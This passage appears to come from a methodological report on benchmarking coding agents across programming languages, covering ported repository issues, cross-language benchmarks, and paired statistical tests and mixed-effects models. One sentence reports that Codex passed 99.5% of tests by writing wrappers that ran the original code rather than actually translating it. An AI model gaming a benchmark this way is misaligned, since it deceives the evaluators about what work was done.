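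Agents should be allowed to use a generator in some cases, such as for Whitespace, whose programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Sharma and colleagues note that ordinary editing tools tend to corrupt these programs without any visible sign. Evaluators therefore have to specify in advance which tools and libraries an agent may use in each language. If they allow generators, they can also run some tasks without them to measure how much of the score depends on the language the generator is written in. For GPT-5.4 in Brainfuck, 50 of the 79 problems it solved depended on that language.

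## Carrying repository tasks into another language

Building a program from scratch doesn't test whether an agent can find its way around someone else's code, which is a large part of a programmer's job. SWE-bench tests that skill with real issues, so the obvious way to compare languages is to pose the same issue in a Python repository and a Rust one. Nobody appears to have published a set of ported issues in which every issue appears in every language. Kabir Khandpur's SWE-bench Multilingual and similar sets use different issues for each language. *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (2025) selects bugs of comparable complexity in four languages, which is only a rough substitute for posing the same bug.

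The existing benchmarks that pose the same problem in several languages use pieces of code smaller than a whole repository. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, lists HumanEvalPack, which has debugging versions of HumanEval in six languages. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Technique* (2026) lists ClassEval-T, a set of classes (bundles of related functions and data) in Python, C++ and Java, with tests.

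### What has to be carried over

A repository issue has six parts that need a counterpart in the new language:

- The code, often tens of thousands of lines.
- The dependencies. Hugo, a website generator, relies on Go's own template language, and Li, Ahmed and colleagues found in *RepoMod-Bench* (2026) that no template library for Rust fully supports it.
- The build. Khandpur discarded about 30% of candidate repositories because they wouldn't build locally or took too long to build or test, and those were in their original languages.
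- The defect.
- The issue text, which may quote error messages, file names or lines of code.
- The tests, including at least one that fails until someone fixes the defect.

The defect can be impossible to carry over. Ou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RustRepoTrans*, collected matching functions from projects that exist both in Rust and in C, Java or Python. One pair comes from a library that detects a text's character encoding. Here are simplified versions of the two functions, first in Python and then in Rust:

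```python
def __init__(self, matches=None):
    self.matches = sorted(matches) if matches else []
```

```rust
fn new(matches: Option<Vec<Match>>) -> Self {
    let mut matches = matches.unwrap_or_default();
    matches.sort();
    Self { matches }
}
```

If the Python programmer had forgotten `if matches else []`, the program would work until someone created the object without a list. Python would then try to sort `None` and raise an error, which a user might report. In Rust, the equivalent mistake is to leave out the line with `unwrap_or_default`. That program doesn't compile, because `sort` needs a list and `matches` might not contain one. No user could run into the bug, and no test could fail because of it.

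An evaluator could plant a similar bug in Rust by writing `matches.unwrap()`, which crashes if the list is missing. But an agent can search for `unwrap`, while the Python mistake is an omission. The Rust version would probably be easier to fix, even for a model that knows both languages equally well.

Keeping only the bugs that every language allows would avoid this problem, but it would narrow the test by excluding common bugs such as failing to check for a missing value in Python or mishandling memory in C. The remaining bugs would mostly be mistakes in logic, such as a wrong formula or an unhandled case.

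### Translating the whole repository

The most direct method is to translate the working repository and then put the bug back. *RepoTransBench* (2024) tested 11 models on the first step, and the best succeeded on 21% of repositories, even after retrying with feedback on its errors. The benchmark has since grown to 1,897 samples, but they cover only 13 of the 42 possible translation directions among its seven languages.

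Most of these benchmarks need tests in the target language. *Skeleton-Guided-Translation* (2025) has 13 Java repositories to translate into C#. The model receives a C# skeleton in which every function has a trivial body, so the C# tests can rely on the names and types. *ReCodeAgent* (2026) describes agents that translate both the code and the tests and examines how equivalent the new tests are to the originals. Any error in the translated tests would carry over into a benchmark built this way.

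Li and colleagues avoid translating tests by choosing 21 programs that people use through a command line or web requests. They converted each program's existing tests to a common format, required the original program to pass all of them, and kept them hidden from the agents. Four agent setups, using Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, passed an average of 91.3% of tests on programs under 10,000 lines and 15.3% on programs over 50,000 lines.

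These results can't be used to compare target languages, because each program is translated into only one. The three programs to translate into Python have fewer than 16,000 lines each, while eight of the eleven to translate into Rust have more than 50,000, so Rust's average could be lower just because its programs are longer.

The low scores also make a usable port look harder to produce than it is. One translation of tokei, a tool that counts lines of code, failed 96% of its tests because its line counts were off by one, which someone preparing a benchmark could correct by hand. The two GPT-5.2 agents scored 2.9% and 5.7% on gitleaks, which searches code for leaked passwords. Li and colleagues attribute these scores to differences between Go's and Rust's text-matching engines, but the two Claude agents passed over 90% of the same tests, so those differences can be overcome. Agents have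 also improved since then. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree almost perfectly in the MirrorCode benchmark without seeing its source code.

Evaluators still have to check that the code was actually rewritten in the new language. In an early trial without rules against shortcuts, Codex passed 99.5% of the tests, but for five of the ten programs it had only written a wrapper that ran the original. A wrapper would be useless for porting a repository issue, since the faulty code would still be in the old language.

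Libraries are a more lasting obstacle. Li and colleagues had to exclude them because a library's users call functions directly instead of typing commands. Many repositories in issue benchmarks are libraries, including Gson, axios and Tokio in SWE-bench Multilingual.

*f2x50* (Surana and Srinivasan, 2026) offers a way to test libraries, using 50 Fortran repositories and 561 checks with fixed inputs. Most checks run a routine from the original repository through a small driver program. An adapter then calls the translated routine with the same input and compares the two results, allowing for small numerical differences. Each target language needs its own adapter, and so far only Python has one. The 446 checks that run original files directly cover only 131 routines in a collection of 6.6 million lines, so a translation could pass them all and still have many faults. Even so, adapters for Rust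 and Julia would let researchers apply the same checks to translations of the same repositories into three languages.

Comparing a program's behaviour before and after translation is harder if its output varies from run to run. *From Translation to Superset* (2026) describes a coding agent ported from Rust to Python. With the same model, both versions solved 25 of 80 terminal tasks, the Rust version alone solved another 13, and the Python version alone solved another 9. The paper attributes the differences to randomness in the model and small differences in the environment. That is plausible, but a real translation fault could easily go unnoticed among 22 disagreements. Replaying the same recorded model responses to both versions would be a stricter check.

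### Recreating an issue in a similar repository

Wang, Zan and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Mirror*, leave the repositories in their original languages and move only the issues. They start with a target project that already has a working build and tests, search GitHub for similar projects, and collect bug fixes and new features from them. For each fix or feature, a language model summarises the faulty behaviour, leaving out details such as variable names and file paths. It then writes a test that passes on the target project, and changes that project's code so the test fails. Reversing this change gives the reference fix. A model then writes a new issue report for the target project.

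This method can carry tasks from one language into another, since Wang and colleagues state in their prompt for selecting issues that the languages of the repositories don't matter. But they don't report how many of their 60,671 tasks came from a project in another language, and they don't pair each task with a runnable version of the original. They wanted training data, which requires neither that count nor the pairing.

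They also tested the method on 100 hand-picked issues for each of four languages.

| Target language | Recreated successfully | Failed to compile or run | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 68% | 2% | 30% |
| JavaScript | 52% | 6% | 42% |
| Go | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Rust | 28% | 36% | 36% |

A crossed set can keep an issue only if the method works in all four languages. At these rates, it could keep at most 28% of issues, and would keep only about 4% if successes in different languages were independent. GPT-4.1 did most of the recreation, and newer models would probably do better. But the issues kept would still tend to be those easiest to express in Rust.

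Three people compared the 184 successful recreations with the original issues. A majority rated 115 as highly consistent, 41 as moderately consistent and 21 as inconsistent, and the other seven had no majority rating. Moderate consistency may be good enough for training, but in a comparison of languages even a small change to the bug can make one version easier.

Another of their experiments suggests that much of a model's score on repository issues has little to do with the language. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 512 recorded agent runs in Go, Rust or JavaScript raised its score on Python issues from 1.0% to between 9.4% and 11.3%. The model had probably learned to use the agent's tools and work through an issue. A model that lacks those skills will fail in every language, which can hide differences in how well it can code in each one.

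### Projects that already exist in several languages

Some organisations maintain the same library in several languages. Google, for example, has official libraries in C++, Java, Python and other languages for Protocol Buffers, a format for storing and exchanging data. When the same bug appears in two such libraries, each may have its own issue, fix and tests. A benchmark could use these as matching tasks without inventing or translating anything.

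The closest existing dataset comes from *Multilingual Code Co-Evolution Using Large Language Models* (2023). It pairs changes in Java projects with changes in their C# ports if they were made within 90 days of each other and the added and deleted lines are similar enough. This matching works because Java and C# look alike and the ports keep similar names. The same rule would miss most matching fixes in Python and Rust. Each pair contains only the methods before and after the change, so someone would still have to find the issue and a test that fails without the fix.

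Bugs that occur in both libraries are also a special group, because many come from a shared design or a misreading of the same specification, whereas coding slips usually affect only one library. Some official libraries wrap the same C code, so a bug in that code needs only one fix. If a model's training data included the Java fix, the model may have an advantage on the C# issue too.

Ou and colleagues used existing ports to study translation. They searched GitHub for phrases such as "Rust version" and matched functions with the help of GPT-4o, and two people checked the matches. In each of the 375 tasks, a model must write the Rust function, given the original function and the relevant parts of the Rust project. DeepSeek-R1 solved 51.5%, compared with 73.7% on earlier benchmarks that don't involve a surrounding project. Every task translates into Rust, so the scores can't be used to compare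 Rust with another language. But the same search could find pairs of projects to check for shared bugs.

### One web service in many frameworks

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) uses a fully crossed design with small web applications. It specifies 28 services, such as a calculator and a message board, and a model has to build each one in 14 frameworks across six languages, for a total of 392 tasks. A framework is a library that provides the basic structure of a web application. The tests send web requests and check the responses, so the same tests work for every framework.

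OpenAI's o1, the best of the 11 models from 2024 and early 2025, wrote correct programs for about 60% of the tasks. Its results were worse in less popular languages and in frameworks that need several files. The choice of frameworks makes these two effects hard to separate.

| Language | Single-file frameworks | Multi-file frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Python | aiohttp, FastAPI, Flask | Django |
| JavaScript | Express, Fastify, Koa | Nest |
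| Go | Fiber, Gin, net/http | – |
| Rust | Actix | – |
| PHP | – | Lumen |
| Ruby | – | Rails |

A low score in PHP could come from the language, from Lumen or from having to produce several files. Comparing Django with Flask, or Nest with Express, gives some idea of how much harder multi-file frameworks are within one language. Having to write several files can't explain a low score in Rust, but Actix itself might be difficult, and testing a second Rust framework would help show whether it is. An overall average also favours models that are good at Python and JavaScript, since these account for eight of the 14 frameworks.

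Vero and colleagues also attacked the finished programs and broke into about half of the correct ones. One weakness in the calculator comes from passing the user's text to `eval`, a function that runs text as code. Python and JavaScript have `eval` built in, which makes it a tempting shortcut, but Go and Rust don't, so the same security bug takes real effort to create in those languages.

BaxBench tasks involve writing new programs rather than fixing issues, and the services are small, with about two endpoints (web addresses) each. But the benchmark could be the easiest starting point for posing the same repairs in each language. An evaluator could take a correct version of a service in each framework and plant the same fault, such as reporting success when a record doesn't exist. The issue could describe the faulty request and response, and the same tests would work in every language.

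However, the evaluators would have to invent the bugs. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* accepts a similar drawback to get matched pairs of repositories. The same team chose the repositories, built both sides of each pair and wrote every task, and the paper warns that any bias in the choice of tasks would carry over to the findings.

### PolyCodeEval shares a method, not repositories

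*PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) uses one evaluation procedure for five languages, but it doesn't pose the same problems in each, because the tasks for each language come from different repositories. Its 2,590 tasks come from 58 repositories: 13 in Python, 12 in Go, and 11 each in JavaScript, Java and C++.

The benchmark keeps the repository the same when the size of the task changes. A model may have to write a whole repository from a description, complete one from a skeleton, or write a single file or function. Yang and colleagues can therefore measure how much a skeleton helps, but not the effect of changing the language.

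Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, with a tool that retrieves related code, wrote fully correct functions in 78.5% of the C++ tasks and 42.1% of the Python ones. The functions come from different projects, so these scores don't show that GPT-5.4 is better at C++. The tests also differ across languages. Java's original tests ran only 31.3% of the code on average, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write more. Java scores may therefore depend more on model-written tests than scores in the other languages do.

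The skeleton experiment also suggests that imposing a file layout on a port can make it less likely to build. Claude Code produced a repository that built for 9 of the 11 Java tasks without a skeleton, but for only 3 with one. Yang and colleagues suggest that the fixed structure was hard to work within. But with skeletons, Codex had exactly the same build rates as Claude Code in Java, C++, Go and JavaScript, so particular skeletons probably caused many of the failures. It was possible to complete the skeletons, since the original code built in the same setup, but they may have left out information that the agents needed.

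### What differs even in a good port

A port with the same behaviour and the same bug can still give the agent a different task, because the code may be organised differently. In the Python version of the encoding library, one function has a `debug` argument, while the Rust version checks a global logging setting, so a bug in passing that argument would have no equivalent in Rust. Rust programmers also often put tests in the same file as the code, so hiding the tests means editing the file that the agent has to repair.

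The port may also be longer than the original or slower to build, and either uses more of the agent's budget. Limiting the number of test runs instead of the time would offset slow builds, though it would hide a delay that Rust programmers face.

Error messages affect the issue text as well as the agent's work. A Python error normally includes the chain of calls that led to it, while a Rust program usually prints only the line where it crashed unless the user asks for more. Copying the Python details into a Rust issue would give the agent a clue that a real user might not have provided. Describing only the input and the wrong result in both issues avoids this, but makes the Python issue less realistic.

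The original code is usually human-written and may be in the model's training data, while the port is new and machine-translated. The port's style could make it harder for the model to follow, or easier if a similar model wrote it.

Researchers could translate the Rust port back into Python and pose the issue a third time. The difference in results between the original and the retranslated Python would show the combined effect of translation and familiarity, since the language is the same. Comparing results on the retranslated Python and the Rust port would then give a better estimate of the language effect, because both would be new, machine-translated code.

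## Analysing the scores

A same-problem comparison produces a table of passes and failures, whether the problems are short functions or whole programs. In the invented results below, a model attempts each of 100 problems once in Python and once in Rust.

| | Solved in Rust | Failed in Rust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in Python | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Failed in Python | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

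Python leads by eight points. Before looking for a cause, we need to know whether a lead of that size could easily be luck.

### Comparing the languages problem by problem

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for the uncertainty in these scores. They start from the standard error, the typical amount by which a score would change with a new set of similar problems. For a model that solves a share p of n problems, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which is 4.6 points for Python and 4.9 for Rust. Someone who knew only the two totals would combine these into a standard error of 6.7 points for the gap. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of about 13 points, so on this calculation the true gap could be anything from a 5-point lead for Rust to a 21-point lead for Python.

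That margin is too wide because it allows for the chance that one language was tested on easier problems, and here both were tested on the same ones. The paired calculation instead uses the Python score minus the Rust score on each problem, which is +1 for the ten problems solved only in Python, −1 for the two solved only in Rust, and 0 for the other 88.

standard error of the gap = √((0.12 − 0.08²) / 100) ≈ 3.4 points

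The margin of error falls to about 6.6 points, so Python's lead is plausibly between 1.4 and 14.6 points. Miller wrote the formulas for comparing two models on the same questions, but they work equally well for comparing one model in two languages.

McNemar's test uses the same information in a different way. It ignores the 88 problems with matching results and looks only at the 12 disagreements. If the language made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour Python or Rust, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2, in either direction, is

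2 × (1 + 12 + 66) / 4,096 ≈ 0.04

This is the p-value, and researchers conventionally treat anything below 0.05 as statistically significant. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) found this exact version of the test too cautious. Its false alarm rate is allowed to reach 5%, but was barely above 3% even with 100 pairs. The paper recommends the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value and gives 0.02 here. The mid-p version's false alarm rate stayed within 5% in all 9,595 scenarios the paper tested.

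Neither version can detect a faulty test. Suppose that four of the ten Python-only problems had faulty Rust tests and that the model's Rust programs were correct. Those four problems would move into the "solved in both" group, raising Rust's score to 66 and leaving 6 problems solved only in Python and 2 only in Rust. The exact p-value would become 0.29, so there would no longer be good evidence of a difference. If only one of the ten problems had faulty Rust tests, the p-value would be 0.065.

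Four bad ports in a hundred is realistic, given what audits of translated tests have found. A small p-value is therefore not reassuring until someone has checked the ports. The 12 disagreements are a good place to start because there are so few of them.

### More runs or more problems

A single run per problem can't show why the model solved ten problems in Python but not in Rust. It may be unable to solve them in Rust, or it may solve them half the time in either language and have failed in Rust by chance. If the model solved 24 problems half the time in each language, chance alone would produce different results on 12 of them on average, six favouring each language.

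Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates these two sources of uncertainty. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same problem. Data noise comes from the choice of problems. With n problems and K runs of each,

variance of the average = (data variance + prediction variance / K) / n

Extra runs reduce only the second term, while extra problems reduce both. In Miller's example, the chance of solving a problem is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Running each problem twice then cuts the variance of a score by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

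Extra runs can help more when the comparison is paired. For two typical models on HumanEval's 164 problems, Wang estimates that a gap must be about 11 points to be significant without pairing and 8 points with it. Combining pairing with averaging over many runs lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons of models.

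The same may not hold for languages. If Rust makes every problem slightly harder, the data noise will be small and repeated runs will help a lot. If it makes a few problems nearly impossible and doesn't affect the rest, the result will depend much more on which problems are in the set, and only adding problems will help. Going from 100 problems to 400 would halve the margin of error in either case.

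### One statistical model for all the scores

Testing every pair of languages separately becomes less reliable as the number of languages grows, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good AI models and compared all six pairs. At least one comparison came out significant in 19% of the simulations, and twelve languages have 66 pairs. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Comparing eleven languages with Python would then require a p-value below 0.0045, so the example's 0.04 would not be significant.

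Researchers can also analyse all the results together. A suitable statistical model predicts the chance that a given AI model solves a given problem in a given language:

log-odds of success = baseline + problem + language + model + problem × language + model × language + problem × model

The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Using it keeps every predicted chance of success between 0% and 100%. The last three terms are interactions, which raise or lower the prediction for a particular combination. An example of a problem × language interaction is a problem that needs very large integers, which is easy in Python but awkward in Rust.

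| Term | Question |
|---|---|
| Problem | How hard is this problem in general? |
| Model | How good is this model in general? |
| Language | Do models tend to score lower in this language? |
| Problem × language | Is this problem unusually hard in this language? |
| Model × language | Is this model unusually weak in this language, compared with the other models? |
| Problem × model | Does this model have unusual trouble with this problem in every language? |

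The language term alone is weak evidence of how well models code in a language, because slow compilers and faulty tests can lower every model's score in that language. A faulty port mostly affects the problem × language term, since it tends to lower every model's score on one problem in one language.

The model × language term comes closest to measuring competence, because all the models are scored with the same tests and compiler in each language. But it measures only relative competence, so if every model is equally bad at OCaml, that weakness is counted in the language term. The harness can also create a false interaction, as it may have done with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's low JavaScript score on Multi-LCB.

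*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) uses a similar analysis for maths problems in different human languages. It estimates how much the model × language term varies, then adds facts about each language, such as how much text exists in it, and checks how much of that variation they explain. This approach could test whether the amount of public code explains why some models are weak in some programming languages, but it would need many more than four languages.

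#### Fixed and random effects

This kind of statistical model is called a mixed-effects model because it treats some terms as fixed and others as random. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats AI models as fixed because researchers choose specific ones and want to know about those. It treats test items as random because they represent all the items that could have been used. By the same reasoning, programming languages should usually be fixed and problems random.

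Random effects also help when there are many combinations and few results for each. *DEPART* (2026), which covers 7 models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 human languages, treats its interactions as random effects so that estimates based on little data move towards zero. It leaves out the three-way interaction of model, benchmark and language because, with one result per combination, that interaction can't be separated from noise. Similarly, a coding benchmark with one run per combination can't distinguish a model that always fails a certain problem in Rust from one that failed it once by chance.

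#### What happens when a term is missing

Two analyses in MultiPL-E (Cassano et al.) reached different conclusions about whether Codex performs better in JavaScript than in Python. The first let the effect of the language vary from problem to problem and found no significant difference (p = 0.43). The later analysis, which examined the prompt's wording, assumed that changing the language had the same effect on every problem, because there were too many other effects to estimate. It found that Codex scored significantly higher in JavaScript (p < 0.0001).

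The standard error fell from about 0.3 to 0.02 because the second analysis treated the 200 programs that Codex wrote for each problem almost as if they were 200 separate problems. The prompts also differed slightly, but that can't explain such a large change. Codex's results on MBPP have similarly tiny standard errors, so the finding that Python differs significantly from every other language there is equally suspect. A safe and simple alternative is to average the runs for each problem and then do a paired comparison.

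#### What the problem term adds

If every problem is attempted equally often in every language, adding a problem term to an ordinary linear model narrows the margin of error without changing the estimated gap, so Python's lead in the example stays at eight points. With only two languages, this analysis is the same as the paired comparison above.

Omitting the problem term makes the estimates less precise. Mandujano Reyes compared six AI models on 1,497 shared questions. With only a term for each question's subject, the standard error of the gap between two models was 1.57 points. Adding a term for each question reduced it to 1.30. In an unbalanced set such as Aider's, a problem term would also change the estimated gap between languages, because it would use the exercises they share to adjust for those they don't.

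The interaction between model and language also depends on the scale. A drop of one unit in log-odds lowers one model's score from 50% to 27%, but a stronger model's only from 95% to 87%. The first model's drop is about three times as large in percentage points, even though the two drops are equal in log-odds. A claim that one model is more sensitive to the language than another should therefore state the scale.

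### Measuring tokens when accuracy barely changes

Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) analysed an agent's costs in this way in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*. Tokenmaxxing means running up an AI bill for its own sake, which they advise against. They drew 100 problems at random from the 499 LiveCodeBench problems that Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues used, and named the set MiniLCB. Five models attempted every problem once in each of Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, for a total of 2,000 runs. The agents could see and run all the tests, and had up to 40 turns and ten minutes per problem.

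This table gives the percentage of problems for which the agent wrote a passing program at some point in the run. Final accuracy can be lower, since an agent sometimes breaks a correct program afterwards.

| Model | Python | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 84 | 82 | 86 | 62 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 84 | 79 | 84 | 77 |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 97 | 97 | 99 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 99 | 98 | 97 |
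| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92 | 96 | 96 | 95 |

The language made little difference to accuracy, except for Gemma in OCaml. Gemma's 22-point drop from Python is significant regardless of which problems it solved in each language. Even in the least favourable case, it would have solved 38 problems only in Python and 16 only in OCaml. Qwen's 7-point drop is less clear. If the problems it solved in only one language split 7 to 0, the exact p-value would be 0.016, but if they split 10 to 3, it would be 0.09. The published totals don't show how they split, so benchmarks should release the result for each problem.

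Token use varied much more. Wu and colleagues fitted a separate mixed-effects model for each AI model, with language as a fixed effect and problem as a random one. They modelled the logarithm of the output token count because a few very hard problems take enormous numbers of tokens. The results are therefore ratios, so 1.44 for OCaml means the agent typically used 44% more tokens in OCaml than in Python on the same problem. The brackets contain 95% intervals.

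| Model | Java | Rust | OCaml | Variance due to problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.85 (0.70–1.04) | 1.07 (0.88–1.31) | 1.44 (1.18–1.75) | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 1.21 (1.03–1.42) | 1.20 (1.02–1.41) | 1.69 (1.44–1.98) | 0.89 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.34 (1.09–1.65) | 1.57 (1.28–1.93) | 1.54 (1.25–1.88) | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.30 (1.18–1.43) | 1.36 (1.24–1.49) | 1.30 (1.19–1.43) | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.18 (1.08–1.28) | 1.16 (1.07–1.26) | 1.28 (1.18–1.39) | 0.97 |

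OCaml cost 1.28 to 1.69 times as much as Python, and all five estimates are clearly above 1. Wu and colleagues say the effect is largest for OCaml in every model, but their estimates for GLM and GPT-5.5 are slightly higher in Rust. The table contains 15 comparisons, so the weakest results, such as Qwen's in Java and Rust, would not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction.

The last column shows the share of the variance in token use that is due to differences between problems, after removing the average effect of the language. It ranges from 0.73 to 0.97, so the choice of problem matters far more than the choice of language. The simple averages were already fair because all four languages had the same 100 problems. The analysis therefore mainly adds precision, although Wu and colleagues present it as a way to separate the effect of the language from the difficulty of the problems.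 With these shares, ignoring the fact that the problems were the same across languages would have made the intervals about two to six times as wide on the logarithmic scale. Sonnet's interval for OCaml would have run from roughly 0.8 to 2, too wide to show any effect.

Because there was only one run per combination, this analysis doesn't count repeated runs as extra problems, but it also can't show whether OCaml consistently costs more on certain problems or did so by chance. It treats each AI model separately, so it doesn't directly test the model × language interaction. The intervals do suggest an interaction, since OCaml's extra cost is clearly larger for Qwen than for Sonnet.

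#### Where the extra tokens went

Program length doesn't explain why runs in OCaml used so many more tokens than runs in Python. For the three open models, the median finished program was 272 tokens in OCaml, about the same as in Java (276), less than in Rust (303) and more than in Python (190). But the median run produced 6,706 tokens in OCaml and 2,548 in Python, so the finished program was a small part of either total.

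Much of the rest went on fixing errors. Wu and colleagues reran the tests on every version of a program that an agent saved. Among Gemma's failed OCaml versions, 92% had compile errors and 8% gave wrong answers. On one problem, Gemma was stuck on the same type errors for 14 steps, at times saving exact copies of earlier attempts. Once it identified the error, the program compiled and passed every test with the algorithm unchanged. This is unusually direct evidence of weak language competence, because the model already had a correct algorithm but couldn't yet write it in valid OCaml.

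However, the token ratios also reflect behaviour that has little to do with competence in the language. Gemma often kept rewriting programs that already passed. In its successful Python runs, it used a median of 1,820 tokens to reach a correct program and another 3,628 afterwards. Agents also used Python for some of their work on problems in other languages. GPT-5.5 ran Python code on 27% of the OCaml problems, so its OCaml token count includes some tokens used on Python.

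Gemma reached the time or turn limit in 51 of its 100 OCaml runs, compared with 18 in Python. The analysis counts only the tokens used up to that point, so the figure of 1.44 probably understates how many more Gemma would have used in OCaml than in Python without the limits.

A ratio for the typical problem can also mislead someone planning a budget. Sonnet's total token use, divided by the number of problems it solved, was 6,099 in Python and 5,648 in OCaml. Python's figure was the highest of the four languages, even though Sonnet usually used fewer tokens in Python, because a few very long runs dominated the total.

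### When a model solves everything

Accuracy can't show a difference between languages if a model solves every problem in all of them, as Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in the Advent of Code test from February 2026. McNemar's test can't show one either, because it relies on problems that the model solved in one language but not in another.

A perfect score on ten puzzle parts is also weak evidence of equal skill. A model that fails a fifth of such parts in Elm would still solve ten in a row about one time in nine. The 120 successes come from the same ten parts repeated in twelve languages, so they are weaker evidence than successes on 120 separate problems. Miller gives the example of MGSM, a maths benchmark that poses each of 250 problems in ten human languages. Allowing for the repetition nearly doubled the standard error of one overall score, from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

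In the forum thread *Benchmarking Haskell LLM proficiency with AOC puzzles* (2026), the tester had concluded from earlier informal trials that the choice of language seemed "less critical than I assumed". The results for the two Claude models fit that conclusion, but those for the weaker models do not. All ten models had perfect runs in Python and Ruby, seven did in Rust, Java and Haskell, and only four did in OCaml, Elm and Elixir. The thread also raises the possibility that the December 2025 puzzles were already in the models' training data, although the tester remembered getting similar results in December.

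In a stricter rerun of the same puzzles, Opus fell from a perfect 120 to 93 and Sonnet from 120 to 91. The rerun allowed 120 seconds per part, gave no help with the unfamiliar language ReScript, and stopped testing a model in a language after its first failure there. Each model failed only three times and lost the other points because it couldn't attempt the remaining parts. Most of the drop reflects setup speed, because both models ran out of time on the first puzzle in ReScript and F#, where the 120 seconds included setting up the language's tools.

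Scores near zero cause the same difficulty. CodeGen solved so few of MultiPL-E's Ruby problems that Cassano and colleagues could not reliably estimate the gap between its Ruby and Python scores. Their estimate was −22 in log-odds, with a standard error of 140.

#### Using cost, time and attempts instead

When accuracy is close to 100% in every language, token use can still differ. GPT-5.5 solved between 97% and 100% of the MiniLCB problems in every language, yet it used about 30% more tokens outside Python. The extra tokens raise the cost, but they aren't proof that GPT-5.5 is 30% worse at the other languages, since some may go on longer programs, extra checking or work in Python. The same limitation applies to the costs in the mini-git experiment, where nearly every program passed. Token counts are safer for comparing languages within one model than for comparing models, because models divide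 text into tokens differently.

Time is harder to interpret. In the first Advent of Code test, Sonnet usually took 15 to 30 seconds per part but needed 239 seconds for one part in Elm. Elm may have been harder for Sonnet, but the test ran each part only once, with ten models working at the same time, so a busy server or a slow compiler could also be the reason. Repeating the run and recording compile time separately would help rule those out.

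The number of attempts can be more informative than the number of problems eventually solved, especially with a record of why each attempt failed. GPT-5.5's first saved program was correct for 90 of the 100 Python problems. In OCaml, at least 27 of its first programs failed, although it eventually solved 97 of the problems. Researchers could score each first saved program as a pass or fail and apply the same paired test. They would need to check what the agent did before saving, because an agent that works out its solution in Python first will look better at OCaml than one that starts in OCaml.
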